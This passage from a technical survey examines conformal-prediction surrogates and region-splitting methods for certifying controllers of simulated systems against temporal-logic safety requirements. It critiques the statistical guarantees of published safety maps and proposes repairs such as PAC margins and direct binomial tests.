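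A degree-2 polynomial can reproduce any plane. With two parameters, it has only six coefficients to estimate from 50 fitting runs, so its errors on new runs should rarely be much larger than the plane's. They should be smaller where ρ is curved. The plane could do better with very few runs, as in the artificial-pancreas experiments, or where outliers distort the polynomial fit. The comparison may also have used a different kernel.

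A Gaussian process with this kernel fits a plane, whose v_min and v_max are at corners of the box, so computing the label needs no optimiser. The more elaborate bounds of Tang and colleagues would matter only for a kernel that can fit a curved surface.

### The F-16 ground-collision case

The weakest published result is for a simulated F-16 that dives towards the ground while a conventional autopilot tries to pull it up. The two parameters are the initial angle of attack, from 0.075 to 0.1 radians, and the initial roll angle, from −0.1 to −0.075 radians. The altitude must stay at or above zero for 10 seconds. With 100 simulations per region, the loop labelled 3.91 percent of Θ safe and 96.09 percent unsafe. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this map matches a dense reference grid less well than their other maps do.

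They blame the shape of ρ, which rises and falls repeatedly over Θ. They think the surrogate follows the failing runs, which are the majority, so its predictions are too low and the loop labels the region unsafe. They suggest running more simulations per region or using another model, such as a deep neural network.

This explanation is incomplete, because a poor fit should also increase d. If the surrogate predicts failure for many passing starts in a region, those starts have large errors in the calibration set. The upper bound v_max + d then rises above zero, and the loop splits the region instead of labeling it unsafe. Under the conformal rule, on average no more than 5 percent of the starts in a region labeled unsafe pass.

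A more likely cause of a large mismatch is the second rule from the 2020 experiments, which calls a minimum-size box unsafe if it contains even one failing run. If passing and failing starts alternate within such boxes, nearly every box contains a failing run. More simulations per region would then make the result worse, because they would find failing runs in even more boxes, but a smaller minimum size would help. The published shares also suggest a coarse map. They equal 10/256 and 246/256 to two decimals, which is consistent with boxes a sixteenth of the width of Θ on each side.

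The kernel is another possible cause. It makes the surrogate a plane, which cannot fit a function that both rises and falls along a straight line, however many runs there are. The plane's slope may also have been wrong. The kernel as printed sets the noise variance to 1 and the prior variance of each slope to 1. With that much noise, fifty runs spread over only 0.025 radians provide little information about a slope, so the fitted slope would be about 0.3 percent of the least-squares value and the surrogate would be almost flat. The program may have avoided this by rescaling the parameters or estimating the noise from the runs.

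### Margins that vary over the region

A single d has to cover all but a fraction α of the errors in a region, even if the largest errors all occur where the robustness is high. Suppose that in one half of a region the prediction is 0.1 and the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. In the other half, the prediction is 2 and the errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. With α = 0.05, d is 0.45, so the lower bound is 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35 and the loop splits the region.

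Lei and colleagues describe a locally weighted conformal margin, which uses a second model, σ̂(θ), to predict the size of the surrogate's error. The procedure divides each calibration error by σ̂(θ) and takes the k-th smallest result, q. The margin at θ is then q × σ̂(θ). In the example, a correct σ̂ would be 0.05 in one half and 0.5 in the other, and q would be 0.95. The lower bounds would be 0.05 and 1.53, so the whole region is safe. The probability is still 1 − α, because the ranking argument also applies to the scaled errors as long as the calibration runs were not used to fit σ̂. The standard deviation of a Gaussian process could also serve as σ̂, though the earlier formula for it does not contain the observed robustness values.

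Quantile regression fits the edges of the interval directly, so the margin can vary with θ. To fit a curve that lies below 95 percent of the robustness values, it penalises a prediction that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low. A calibration set is then used to correct the curve up or down. Under a deterministic simulator, each θ has only one robustness value, so a perfectly flexible model would reproduce ρ. In practice, the curve is lower where the model fits badly, as it should be if it is used to label regions safe.

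Qin and colleagues expect both techniques to give much shorter intervals. Bounding a region would then mean minimising μ̂ − qσ̂ or the lower quantile curve instead of μ̂. If μ̂ and σ̂ are both ReLU networks, a verifier can still bound μ̂ − qσ̂.

### Training for small quantiles instead of small averages

Most regression methods minimise the average squared error, but the margin d depends on a high quantile of the errors. A model can have a small average error and still make very large errors in 6 percent of runs, and at α = 0.05 those runs determine d. Hashemi and colleagues therefore train their surrogate to reduce the quantile.

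Their surrogate is a network that predicts the entire run, meaning every state variable at every time step. For each training run, they multiply the error in each component by a weight wⱼ and take the largest result, R. The training adjusts the network, the weights and an extra number q together. One part of the loss is

δ × max(R − q, 0) + (1 − δ) × max(q − R, 0)

averaged over the runs, which is smallest when q equals the δ-quantile of R. The other part is q × (1/w₁ + 1/w₂ + …), the total width of the resulting margins. Minimising both pushes the network towards errors whose δ-quantile is small. A separate calibration set then gives the final margin for R, and dividing it by wⱼ gives the margin for component j.

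Hashemi and colleagues compared quantile training with squared-error training on a noisy system with two state variables, using 100,000 training runs of 50 steps each. The quantile-trained network gave visibly tighter bounds on the runs at the 95 percent level. But it also learned its weights during training, whereas the squared-error version used weights fixed by the largest training errors, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the new loss from that of the better weights.

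Taking one maximum over all components also greatly reduces the number of calibration runs. An earlier method by the same group calibrated each component separately and divided the permitted error probability among them. A drone with 12 state variables and 100 time steps has 1,200 components. At a confidence of 99.99 percent, the earlier method needs at least 24 million calibration runs, whereas the single maximum needs about 10,000. Hashemi and colleagues used 20,000, plus 40,000 runs for training, which took about two hours. This is still impractical for a slow simulator, since 40,000 runs at 2.34 minutes each would take 65 days.

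### Fitting the run or the dynamics

Predicting the run instead of ρ also removes one source of kinks from the function being fitted. In the simplified mountain car, ρ is the larger of two margins, v − 0.05 and −v − 0.05. Each margin is a straight line, so a linear model can fit both exactly. Applying the STL rules to the predicted margins gives ρ, including its kink. The conformal procedure stays the same, with the robustness of the predicted run used as μ̂(θ) and compared with the true ρ on held-out runs. The same surrogate can also work for several requirements.

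But bounding μ̂ over a region becomes harder. For velocities between −0.5 and 0.5, both margins have a minimum of −0.55, so taking the larger of the two minima gives a lower bound of −0.55, while the true minimum of ρ is −0.05. Splitting the region at v = 0 gives the exact minimum, but requirements with many time steps need many such splits. Jumps also remain, because a switch in the controller's action changes the run.

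A surrogate can instead learn the dynamics, the rule that takes the system from one state to the next. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) argue that models of ρ scale poorly with the number of input parameters and do not capture how the system behaves over time. A 40-second run of the levitating magnet, sampled every 0.01 seconds, gives 4,000 observations of the dynamics but only one value of ρ.

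Their program first trains a small neural network, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, to predict the rate of change of the magnet's state. It then searches for a short formula that behaves like the network, because a formula speeds up the next step, in which an optimiser looks for the reference signal that gives the formula the lowest robustness. The program runs this signal in the real simulator. If the requirement still holds, it adds the new run to the training data and repeats the process.

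For the magnet's original tolerance and the slightly looser one, the program found a failing run within four rounds in all ten trials. That is far fewer simulations than uniform random sampling needed in the 2026 competition, although the two tests restricted the reference signal differently. On a third, harder requirement, the program succeeded in six of ten trials, with an average of 4.8 simulations. In one example, the formula predicted a robustness of −2.13 and the simulator returned −2.01.

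Kötz and colleagues search only for failures and do not label regions. Their optimiser is local and replaces each minimum and maximum in the STL rules with a smooth approximation. This is acceptable for a search because a real simulation checks every candidate. A labelling loop could use the learned dynamics as its surrogate, with a margin from held-out runs to cover the errors that accumulate over time. But it would need reachability analysis of the learned model to find a valid v_min, and that analysis would have the same growing overestimates that affect sound verifiers.

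## How regions are split and what this costs in many dimensions

Every region the loop examines needs its own m simulations, so the computation needed to build a map depends mainly on how many regions the splitting rule creates. The rule determines which sides of an undecided region to cut, and where.

### Random halving

The basic algorithm of Qin and colleagues picks one parameter at random and halves the region along it. For the mountain car, it might first halve the range of positions, then the range of velocities.

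This rule does not use the simulation results. Suppose ρ depends on only one of five parameters. A cut along that parameter narrows the spread v_max − v_min, but on average four out of five cuts are along the other parameters. Each of those cuts splits an undecided region into two that are just as undecided and need 100 runs each.

### Cuts guided by a Gaussian process

Qin and colleagues' other rule fits a Gaussian process to the region, finds the point where the process's standard deviation s is greatest, and splits the region at that point along every parameter. With k parameters, this gives 2^k boxes that share the point as a corner, so two parameters give 4 boxes, five give 32 and ten give 1,024.

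A variant uses the mean minus the standard deviation, μ̂ − s, which is below zero where low robustness is plausible under the model. In 2020, Fan and colleagues cut at points where this difference is about zero. In the earlier one-dimensional example, μ̂ is 0.8 − θ, so if s is 0.15 everywhere, the cut falls at θ = 0.65. With d = 0.10, the left piece has a lower bound of 0.05 and is safe, so the first cut settles 65 percent of Θ instead of 50. The 2024 pseudocode always cuts at the maximum of the chosen function, which for μ̂ − s is the point where the model most strongly predicts success, not where the difference is about zero, as intended.

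The two papers compare the rules on the mountain car, with 100 simulations per region. The middle row appears only in the 2020 version.

| Splitting rule | Regions | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random halving | 457 | 89.01% | 10.99% |
| Cut where μ̂ − s is about zero | 481 | 89.23% | 10.77% |
| Cut where s is greatest | 364 | 88.72% | 11.28% |

The two methods produce nearly the same maps, but cutting where uncertainty is greatest takes 20 percent fewer regions than random halving. Qin and colleagues say that other systems gave similar results, but they give no figures. They also report no repeated runs, although the samples and the choice of which side to halve are both random.

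The 2024 article calls these numbers "regions explored", but they probably count only the regions in the final map. After c cuts into four boxes, the loop has examined 1 + 4c regions, of which 1 + 3c remain. The number 364 fits 1 + 3c with c = 121, but no whole number c gives 1 + 4c = 364. The loop therefore examined 485 regions, which took 48,500 simulations. If 457 is also a final count, random halving made 456 cuts and examined 913 regions, so the guided rule used 47 percent fewer simulations. Much of that reduction comes from cutting both sides at once, which skips the intermediate regions, rather than from where the cut falls.

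The kernel that Qin and colleagues print should make the rule fail altogether, because it gives a linear surrogate. The variance of a linear fit is lowest near the middle of the data and highest at a corner of the box. For a line fitted by least squares to 50 evenly spread runs, s is about twice as large at the ends as in the middle. A cut at a corner doesn't divide the region, so the loop would keep putting the same region back on the worklist.

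Neither paper mentions this problem, but the published counts show that the program avoided it. All 32 region counts in the article's comparison with other risk estimates have the form 1 + 3c, the number of regions that c cuts would give if each produced exactly four boxes. The program may have used a different kernel, kept the cut point away from the edges, or cut each side in the middle. Repeatedly halving both sides would explain the 256ths in the F-16 ground-collision result and the safe share of 67.18 percent in the level-flight case, which is within 0.01 percentage points of 172/256. The shares for a third F-16 case do not fit this pattern. If the program did cut in the middle, the comparison provides little evidence about the value of the Gaussian process.

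### Probabilistic branch and bound

Probabilistic branch and bound labels regions without a regression model. Huang, Maneekul and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Study of Probabilistic Branch and Bound with Multilevel Importance Sampling*, describe it for a user who wants to find, say, the 20 percent of inputs with the lowest function values:

1. Draw random points in the undecided regions and estimate, with a confidence interval, the value that separates the lowest 20 percent from the rest.
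2. Find the regions whose sampled values all lie on the same side of that interval.
3. Draw further points there, up to a total of N. If all of them agree, keep the region as part of the target set or discard it.
4. Cut the undecided regions along their longest side into B equal parts, and repeat until they are too small to cut.

The threshold for an STL requirement is already known to be zero, so a region would count as safe if all N runs in it passed. N follows from the same reasoning as the 59-run rule. With Huang and colleagues' settings, N is 91 for the whole space and rises by about 27 with each halving, because the permitted error probability has to be shared among more regions.

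The guarantee is that the total volume of wrongly discarded regions and the total volume of wrongly kept regions each stay below a tolerance with probability at least (1 − α)⁴, which is 66 percent for α = 0.1. If the tolerance is 2.5 percent of the space, most of a region that fills 3 percent of the space could be misclassified without breaking the guarantee.

Huang and colleagues counted the function evaluations the algorithm needed before it kept its first region, and averaged the counts over ten repeats. Their improved version splits only the most promising regions and samples more heavily where it has found low values.

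| Parameters | Rosenbrock, original | Rosenbrock, improved | Shifted sine, original | Shifted sine, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,610 | 1,527 | 3,289 | 1,270 |
| 5 | 74,715 | 31,782 | 2,988 | 1,490 |
| 7 | 1,134,184 | 215,721 | 3,696 | 1,629 |
| 10 | 17,856,257 | 10,765,121 | 96,176 | 29,965 |

The shape of the function and the number of pieces per cut, B, matter as much as the number of parameters. The figures above are for B = 2. With B = 4, the original algorithm needed 42.9 million evaluations for the ten-parameter Rosenbrock function and 57.8 million for the shifted sine. This is a reason to avoid rules that produce 2^k boxes at once, although Huang and colleagues cut only one side at a time.

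*Non-linear Multi-objective Optimization with Probabilistic Branch and Bound* (2025) extends the algorithm to several objectives, and *A Consistency-Centric Approach to Set-Based Optimization with Multiple Models of Unranked Fidelity* (2026) uses it to search with several models whose relative accuracy is unknown.

### The cost of following a boundary

The boundary between passing and failing starts normally has one dimension fewer than Θ, so it is a curve with two parameters and a surface with three. Suppose each of the k parameters runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest cells are 1/32 wide. A flat boundary perpendicular to one parameter's axis then passes through one layer of 32^(k−1) cells.

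The table also gives the total number of regions examined, assuming that the loop halves every side of a region at once and immediately labels any region that the boundary does not cross.

| Parameters k | Boundary cells | Regions examined | Simulations at 100 per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 125 | 12,500 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 2,729 | 272,900 |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 2.24 million | 224 million |

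If each simulation takes a hundredth of a second, the five-parameter map takes 26 days on one processor. At 2.34 minutes per simulation, as in Li and colleagues' driving experiments, it would take almost 1,000 years.

A slanted or curved boundary can cross more cells, and the boundary of a small pocket of failures crosses fewer. In the flat example, halving the cell width multiplies the number of boundary cells by 2 in two dimensions and by 16 in five. For any continuous function with values on both sides of the threshold, the number grows at least this fast as the cells shrink, and it can grow faster. The lower bound follows from a theorem in *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020).

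They contrast this with searching for a function's minimum, which is usually at a few isolated points. Depending on the function's shape near those points, the search may need very few evaluations even in many dimensions. This is one reason falsification can work on problems where a full map is infeasible.

Bachoc and colleagues also worked out how many evaluations an algorithm needs to return a set that contains every point where the function equals the threshold and only points where it is within ε of the threshold. In the worst case, the number grows as (1/ε)^(k/β), where β measures smoothness and is at most 2 in their analysis. Ignoring constants, k = 5 parameters and ε = 0.01 require ten billion evaluations for β = 1 and 100,000 for β = 2. Smoother functions need fewer evaluations because a good local model can cover a larger cell. The robustness of a learned controller often has kinks,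 which limit β to 1, and the analysis does not apply where the robustness jumps.

### The charge of combinatorial explosion

Esposito and Picchiami (2022), in *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification*, argue that the conformal method "suffers from a combinatorial explosion in high dimensions" because it tries to learn an accurate surrogate in each subregion. Qin and colleagues concede that random halving has this problem and propose the Gaussian-process rule to fix it.

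The remedy reduces the number of regions by a constant factor at best. Even if the 47 percent reduction carried over to five parameters, more than a million regions would remain in the example above. The bounds of Bachoc and colleagues apply to every splitting rule, so choosing better cut points cannot remove the exponential growth in the worst case.

The published experiments do not test the reply either. The mountain car has two parameters. The artificial-pancreas cases have up to five, but those with three or more were found entirely safe, so the loop had no boundary to follow. The minimum region size in those cases was also half the width of Θ, far too coarse to follow a boundary closely.

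A coarser map is a more effective remedy. With cells 1/8 wide instead of 1/32, the five-parameter example needs 8,737 regions and about 874,000 simulations instead of 224 million. However, the layer of boundary cells then fills 12.5 percent of Θ instead of 3.1 percent. An engineer who only needs a safe operating regime may well accept that.

Esposito and Picchiami fit one surrogate to the whole space instead of splitting it into regions. They estimate the surrogate's average relative error from further simulations, then use it to estimate the average of a performance measure. On a simulated water-pumping system, this took 5,471 simulations and 32 minutes, compared with about 60,600 simulations and six hours without a surrogate. The two estimates were 0.148 and 0.147.

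The number of samples these estimates need does not depend on the number of parameters, although a surrogate with more inputs may need more training runs to be accurate enough. But like statistical model checking, the method gives a single result for all conditions instead of a map.

### Reusing simulations after a split

When the loop splits a region, some of the old runs fall inside each piece and can be reused. If a region with 100 runs is halved, each half contains about 50, so reuse could save half the new simulations. If the region is cut into 32 boxes, each box contains only about three. Reuse therefore saves the smallest share of simulations when there are many parameters and every side is cut at once, which is also when the map takes the most computation.

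An engineer can always reuse old runs to fit the surrogate. The simplest condition for a valid margin, given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is that the fitting data are independent of the calibration data and the new point. Fresh calibration runs drawn at random from the new piece meet this condition, no matter how the loop chose the piece. After halving a piece, the loop could fit μ̂ to the 50 inherited runs and simulate only 50 new ones for calibration.

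Reusing calibration runs for calibration after a split is riskier. *LoBoost* (Santos, Coscrato and colleagues, 2026) states that each cell of a partition can be calibrated with the runs that fall inside it, provided that the partition does not depend on the calibration results. Its method takes the cells from the leaves of regression trees fitted to separate data, so one calibration set can serve every cell. The position of a cut at the point of greatest s also meets this condition if the Gaussian process was trained only on the fitting runs.

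The guarantee can fail if the calibration errors influence where the region is cut. Suppose a tenth of all starts, scattered evenly along one parameter, have a large error and the rest have none. Among 100 calibration runs, about ten have large errors, and the widest stretch without one covers 27 percent of the range on average. It contains about 25 runs, all with no error. If an engineer cuts at the ends of this stretch and reuses those runs to calibrate the new piece, the margin d for α = 0.05 is zero. Yet a tenth of new starts in the piece still have a large error, twice the 5 percent permitted.

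The labelling loop violates the condition even if it always cuts in the middle. It splits a region only when the interval contains zero, and the interval's width depends on d, which comes from the calibration errors. A large d makes a split more likely, so the inherited errors may tend to be too large, which would err on the side of caution. But they are no longer exchangeable with the error of a new run, so the proof does not cover them. Part-X avoids this problem because its Gaussian processes do not need random draws.

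Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, study the same difficulty when choosing between models. Picking the model with the narrowest interval and calibrating it on the same runs lowers coverage. With five models, 50 calibration runs and α = 0.05, a bound they cite from earlier work guarantees only 77 percent coverage. Using separate runs to choose and calibrate the model restores 95 percent but leaves fewer runs for each step. Their method keeps the guarantee without this extra split because it treats the new point like the calibration points when choosing the model.

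### Cutting along fewer parameters

If ρ depends mainly on two of five parameters, the loop can split regions along only those two. The flat boundary in the earlier example then crosses 32 cells instead of a million. The conformal guarantee still holds because the loop still samples all five parameters at random. Any effect of the other three adds to the error in the calibration runs, which increases d.

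A linear surrogate makes it easy to choose which side of a box to halve. The spread over the box, v_max − v_min, is the sum of each parameter's absolute slope times the box's width in that direction. For μ̂ = 0.3 + θ₁ + 0.1θ₂ on the unit square, the spread is 1.1. Halving θ₁ reduces it to 0.6, while halving θ₂ reduces it only to 1.05. Li and colleagues used a similar idea when they halved driving scenarios along the most influential parameter.

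Pedrielli, Huang and Zabinsky (2021), in *Using Gaussian Processes to Automate Probabilistic Branch & Bound for Global Optimization*, choose which parameter to cut along by trying each possible cut on fitted Gaussian processes. For every piece, they estimate the probabilities that the algorithm could keep it and that it could discard it. They cut along the parameter for which these two probabilities differ most on average. This takes many predictions but no extra simulations. They tested the method only on functions of two variables, where picking the right parameter gains little.

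Qin and colleagues suggest combining their regression step with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, but they did not try it. Running the analysis on the sampled parameter values alone would only recover the distribution the user supplied. It would have to use the surrogate's slopes in different regions to find the directions that affect robustness.

Pedrielli, Huang and Zabinsky also point to additive models from Bayesian optimisation, which represent a function of many variables as a sum of functions of a few variables each. STL robustness is often a minimum of several margins, so a sum may fit it poorly even when each margin depends on only one or two parameters. Fitting a separate surrogate to each margin, as Quindlen did for systems with several requirements, would preserve the margins' simple structure.

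## What a "safe" label guarantees

The figure of 95 percent attached to a safe region S can stand for at least four different claims:

- Complete safety: every θ in S satisfies the requirement.
- 95 percent safety: at least 95 percent of the starts in S, weighted by the user's distribution, satisfy it.
- 95 percent safety with stated confidence: the procedure would label a region safe without 95 percent safety in, say, at most 1 of 100 repetitions with new simulations.
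- 95 percent coverage on average: the surrogate's error stays within d for at least 95 percent of new starts, averaged over all the calibration sets that the procedure might have drawn.

Conformal inference proves only the average claim, which is about the interval, not the label. Published results often sound stronger. Qin and colleagues describe most of their blood-glucose parameter spaces as a "100% safe region with 95% confidence", which reads like complete safety. Fan and colleagues write that they could prove two lane-keeping requirements over a region with 95 percent confidence, although they also note that the probability in their theorem is marginal.

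### How much coverage varies

Once the calibration runs are finished, d is fixed, and so is the realised coverage, which is the share of new starts whose error is at most d. The engineer doesn't know this share, but does know its exact distribution over possible calibration sets if the errors are continuous.

To see why, replace each calibration error by the share of all starts that have a smaller error. These shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the surrogate. The realised coverage is the k-th smallest of them, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. With 100 runs per region, n is 50 and k is 49. Coverage is then below some level t if at least 49 of the 50 uniform numbers are below t, which has probability

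t⁵⁰ + 50 t⁴⁹ (1 − t).

For t = 0.95 this is 0.279, and for t = 0.90 it is 0.034.

| Calibration runs n | k | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 95% | Chance of coverage below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 95.0% | 38% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 49 | 96.1% | 28% | 3.4% |
| 500 | 476 | 95.0% | 47% | under 0.01% |

More calibration runs make very low coverage rare, but not coverage below 95 percent, because the formula for k sets the average at just over 95 percent. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) give a similar example in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*. With 30 calibration runs and a target of 90 percent, coverage falls below 85 percent in about 15 percent of draws. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that if errors can be equal, the beta distribution is a lower bound, so ties can only improve coverage.

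An engineer draws one calibration set per region and keeps it. On a map of 364 regions chosen in advance, about 102 would have coverage below 95 percent, and about 12 would have coverage below 90 percent. Many of these regions could still be safe, because an error larger than d does no harm where the robustness is high.

The ordinary margin also supports a claim at a stated confidence level, but with a higher error rate. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) credits this connection to Vladimir Vovk. For n = 50 and k = 49, coverage is at least 90.9 percent with 95 percent confidence.

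### The label is a selection

The 95 percent probability for the interval does not imply that a new run from a region labelled safe passes with probability 95 percent. The loop uses the calibration errors to decide which regions to call safe, so it is more likely to select regions whose calibration errors happened to be small.

Suppose the loop labels S safe and a new run from S then violates the requirement. By the earlier argument for safe labels, the surrogate's error at that start must be larger than d. The conformal theorem limits how often such errors occur, so

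P(S gets a safe label and a new run violates) ≤ α.

The engineer wants to know how often runs violate the requirement in regions that have the label. Dividing by the probability of the label gives

P(a new run violates, given a safe label) ≤ α / P(S gets a safe label).

If the loop would label the region safe in 95 of 100 repetitions, the bound is 5.3 percent, barely above α. At 50 of 100 repetitions, the bound is 10 percent, and at 5 or fewer it is at least 100 percent and therefore uninformative.

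The difference matters in the following example. Suppose a tenth of the starts in a region, scattered evenly, have ρ = −1 and the rest have ρ = +1. The surrogate predicts +1 everywhere, so every error is either 0 or 2. With n = 50 and k = 49, d is the second-largest error. If at most one calibration run fails, which has probability 3.4 percent, then d is 0, the lower bound is 1, and the region gets a safe label. Every region labeled safe this way has a failure rate of 10 percent.

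The conformal theorem still holds here. In the other 96.6 percent of cases, d is 2, and the interval from −1 to 3 is useless because it contains every possible result. Average coverage is 99.7 percent only because of these intervals.

Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, make the same objection to conformal guarantees with stated confidence when the scores only record pass or fail. The procedure can reach its confidence level by predicting "pass or fail" often enough, so the level does not bound the failure rate. They identify three 2024 papers on the safety of control systems and autonomous robots that made this mistake.

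The selection problem also arises in other fields. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which more than 30 percent of the prediction sets that looked promising missed the true outcome, although α was 0.01. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) gives the example of a treatment policy that is safe on average over all patients but not for those it sends to surgery. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) avoids overstating its guarantee for planned driving trajectories. The guarantee limits how often a trajectory is both certified and too close to an obstacle, and the paper notes that this is not a guarantee for certified trajectories alone.

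### The theorem about all safe regions together

Fan and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both state a theorem that a new start drawn from all the safe regions of the finished map together satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − α. Their proof uses the law of total probability to average over the regions. That step would be correct if the failure rate in each region, given its safe label, were at most α, but the conformal theorem does not guarantee this.

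The scattered failures above are a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose a tenth of the starts fail in every part of Θ, however small. The loop usually can't label a region, so it splits the region and tries again with new runs. Each attempt has a 3.4 percent chance of wrongly labelling a region safe. After ten levels of splitting, 29 percent of Θ is labelled safe on average. The failure rate there is 10 percent, above the theorem's limit of 5 percent.

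Failures of real controllers are rarely so scattered. If they cluster in one part of Θ, splitting soon separates them from the rest, and most of the safe regions would get the same label in nearly every repetition. The published maps may therefore be much better than the counterexample suggests, but the theorem does not prove that they are.

### A bound that survives

A weaker statement about the whole map does hold, provided that every region gets new simulations. The runs that led the loop to examine a region S all came from earlier levels of splitting, so as far as the new runs are concerned, S might as well have been fixed in advance. For a random start in S, the probability that S gets a label that is wrong for this start is at most α. Adding this up over all the regions at all levels gives

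expected wrongly labelled share of Θ ≤ α × (p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + …)

where p₀ is 1, for Θ itself, and pⱼ is the expected share of Θ that the loop explores after j rounds of splitting. A start is wrongly labelled if it fails in a safe region or passes in an unsafe one. The bound covers unsafe labels only if they come from the interval, and not from the rule that a single failing run makes a small box unsafe.

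In the earlier one-dimensional example, the loop explored all of Θ twice (once whole and once in halves), then the right half, then the last quarter. If it explored the same regions every time, the sum would be 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.75. The bound would then be 2.75α, or 13.75 percent of Θ for α = 0.05. Safe regions made up 75 percent of Θ, so on average up to 18 percent (13.75/75) of the starts in them could fail.

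This bound can be too weak to be useful. In the F-16 ground-collision case, 3.91 percent of Θ was safe. The published shares suggest that the smallest boxes were a sixteenth of Θ's width on each side. If so, there were up to five levels, and the bound could be as high as 25 percent of Θ, more than six times the safe area.

Dividing α among the levels tightens the bound. With four levels and α = 0.0125 at each, the expected share of Θ that is wrongly labelled is at most 5 percent. Each region then needs at least 79 calibration runs instead of 19.

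### Conformal methods that allow for selection

Jin and Ren describe a method that keeps the conformal guarantee valid for selected cases. For each new case, it uses only the calibration cases that could have swapped places with the new one without changing the selection. Given the selection, these are still exchangeable with the new case, so the usual ranking argument applies. The selection rule must not depend on the order of the calibration data, and the loop's labels meet this condition because they use only the sorted errors. One of the rules they work out selects cases whose ordinary interval lies above a threshold, much like a safe label.

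For the scattered failures, suppose the region has a safe label and none of the 50 calibration runs failed. A failing new run could swap places with any of them, because one failure among 50 still leaves d at 0. The method would therefore use all 50 runs, and the corrected interval would exclude failure. If one calibration run had failed, a failing new run could swap places only with that one, because any other swap would put two failures in the calibration set and the region would lose its label. One run is too few to exclude anything at α = 0.05, so the corrected interval would have to include −1.

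About 85 percent of the safe labels in this example involve one failed calibration run, so the method gives reason to doubt most of them. Given a safe label, the corrected interval covers 98.5 percent of new runs, as it should. But an engineer who then keeps only the regions whose corrected interval is positive is making a second selection, and a tenth of the starts in those regions still fail.

If a tenth of the starts in a region fail, the region's failure rate is 10 percent whether or not a procedure labels it safe. Any procedure can only control how often it gives such a region a safe label, and that frequency is what a claim with stated confidence describes.

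### Repairs with stated confidence

The simplest fix is the PAC margin described earlier, which uses the largest calibration error as d. The chance of coverage below 95 percent is then 0.95ⁿ, or just under 1 percent for n = 90 calibration runs. A region in which more than 5 percent of starts fail therefore gets a safe label at most 1 percent of the time.

A whole map needs a larger n than a single region does, because each region adds another chance of a bad margin. With 364 regions fixed in advance, the probability that any margin is bad is at most 364 × 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 1 percent at n = 205. This bound covers every region, so it still holds after the safe regions are selected. If all the margins are good, at least 95 percent of the starts pass in each safe region, and therefore in the safe regions combined. At n = 205, the published theorem thus holds with 99 percent confidence.

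The loop chooses its regions as it goes, but the calculation still works if the number of regions is capped and each one gets new runs, because it can be applied to the regions in the order they are examined. For the 485 regions that the loop probably examined for the mountain car, n rises to 211 calibration runs per region, or about 102,000 in total, compared with about 24,000 at 50 per region. Doubling the number of regions adds only 14 runs to each.

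The repair also makes d larger, so more regions will stay unknown. If 1 percent of the starts in a region lie next to a jump in ρ, 211 calibration runs have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them. An engineer can use the second-largest error instead of the largest, but must decide to do so before seeing the errors. For a single region at 99 percent confidence, using the second-largest error takes 130 calibration runs instead of 90.

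### Testing without a surrogate

A claim about the share of failing starts does not need a surrogate. Under the earlier rule, 59 passing runs are enough to claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of starts are safe. The loop uses 100 runs per region but supports only the average claim.

A direct test can also bound the failure rate when some runs fail. If k of M runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the highest failure rate that gives at least a 5 percent chance of k or fewer failures. For example, one failure in 100 runs gives an upper bound of 4.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. Coppola and Mazo recommend Clopper–Pearson intervals for safety certification.

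Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared the direct test with a conformal bound. They estimated the set of states that an oscillator could reach, then bounded the probability that a new run would end outside that set, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. The conformal error rate must be fixed before the test, so using the observed number of violations requires a correction for every number that might have occurred. With 1,500 test runs, the direct test gave an average bound of 2.26 percent and the conformal method 2.80 percent. With 15,000 runs, the bounds were 0.73 and 0.84 percent. Dietrich and colleagues generally recommend the direct test, though they consider conformal prediction useful for adjusting a poor estimate of the set.

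A direct test after the labelling loop has finished would improve the result. The safe area is then fixed, so the engineer can draw 59 new starts from it at random. If all of them pass, the engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the area labelled safe is in fact safe. For the mountain car, this would add about 0.1 percent to the number of simulations and replace the faulty theorem with a valid statement. The test would not guarantee that any individual region is safe. If a run fails, the engineer has to use the Clopper–Pearson bound rather than draw another 59 starts.

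The loop itself could also withhold a safe label from any region where at least one of its 100 runs failed, which would require no new simulations. A region where a tenth of the starts fail would pass all 100 runs with probability 0.003 percent, compared with the 3.4 percent chance of a safe label in the scattered example. Over 364 regions fixed in advance, these probabilities add up to just under 1 percent, so with 99 percent confidence, no region where more than a tenth of the starts fail would get a safe label. Fan and colleagues say that one of their mountain-car experiments split regions containing a known failing run, which is close to this rule, but their pseudocode does not include it.

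The surrogate is still worth keeping because it shows where robustness is low and helps decide where to split the parameter space. It can also prevent a safe label when every run passed but the trend in the results suggests a failure in a corner the samples missed. However, a direct test gives a stronger statistical claim with fewer runs.

### Rare failures

A failure rate of 5 percent would be unacceptable for most aircraft or cars. Confirming a lower rate takes many more runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 start in 1,000 fails, a direct test needs 2,995 runs without a failure. For 1 in a million, it needs about 3 million. At 2.34 minutes per run, as in the driving experiments of Li and colleagues, testing a single region would take about five days for the first rate and 13 years for the second.

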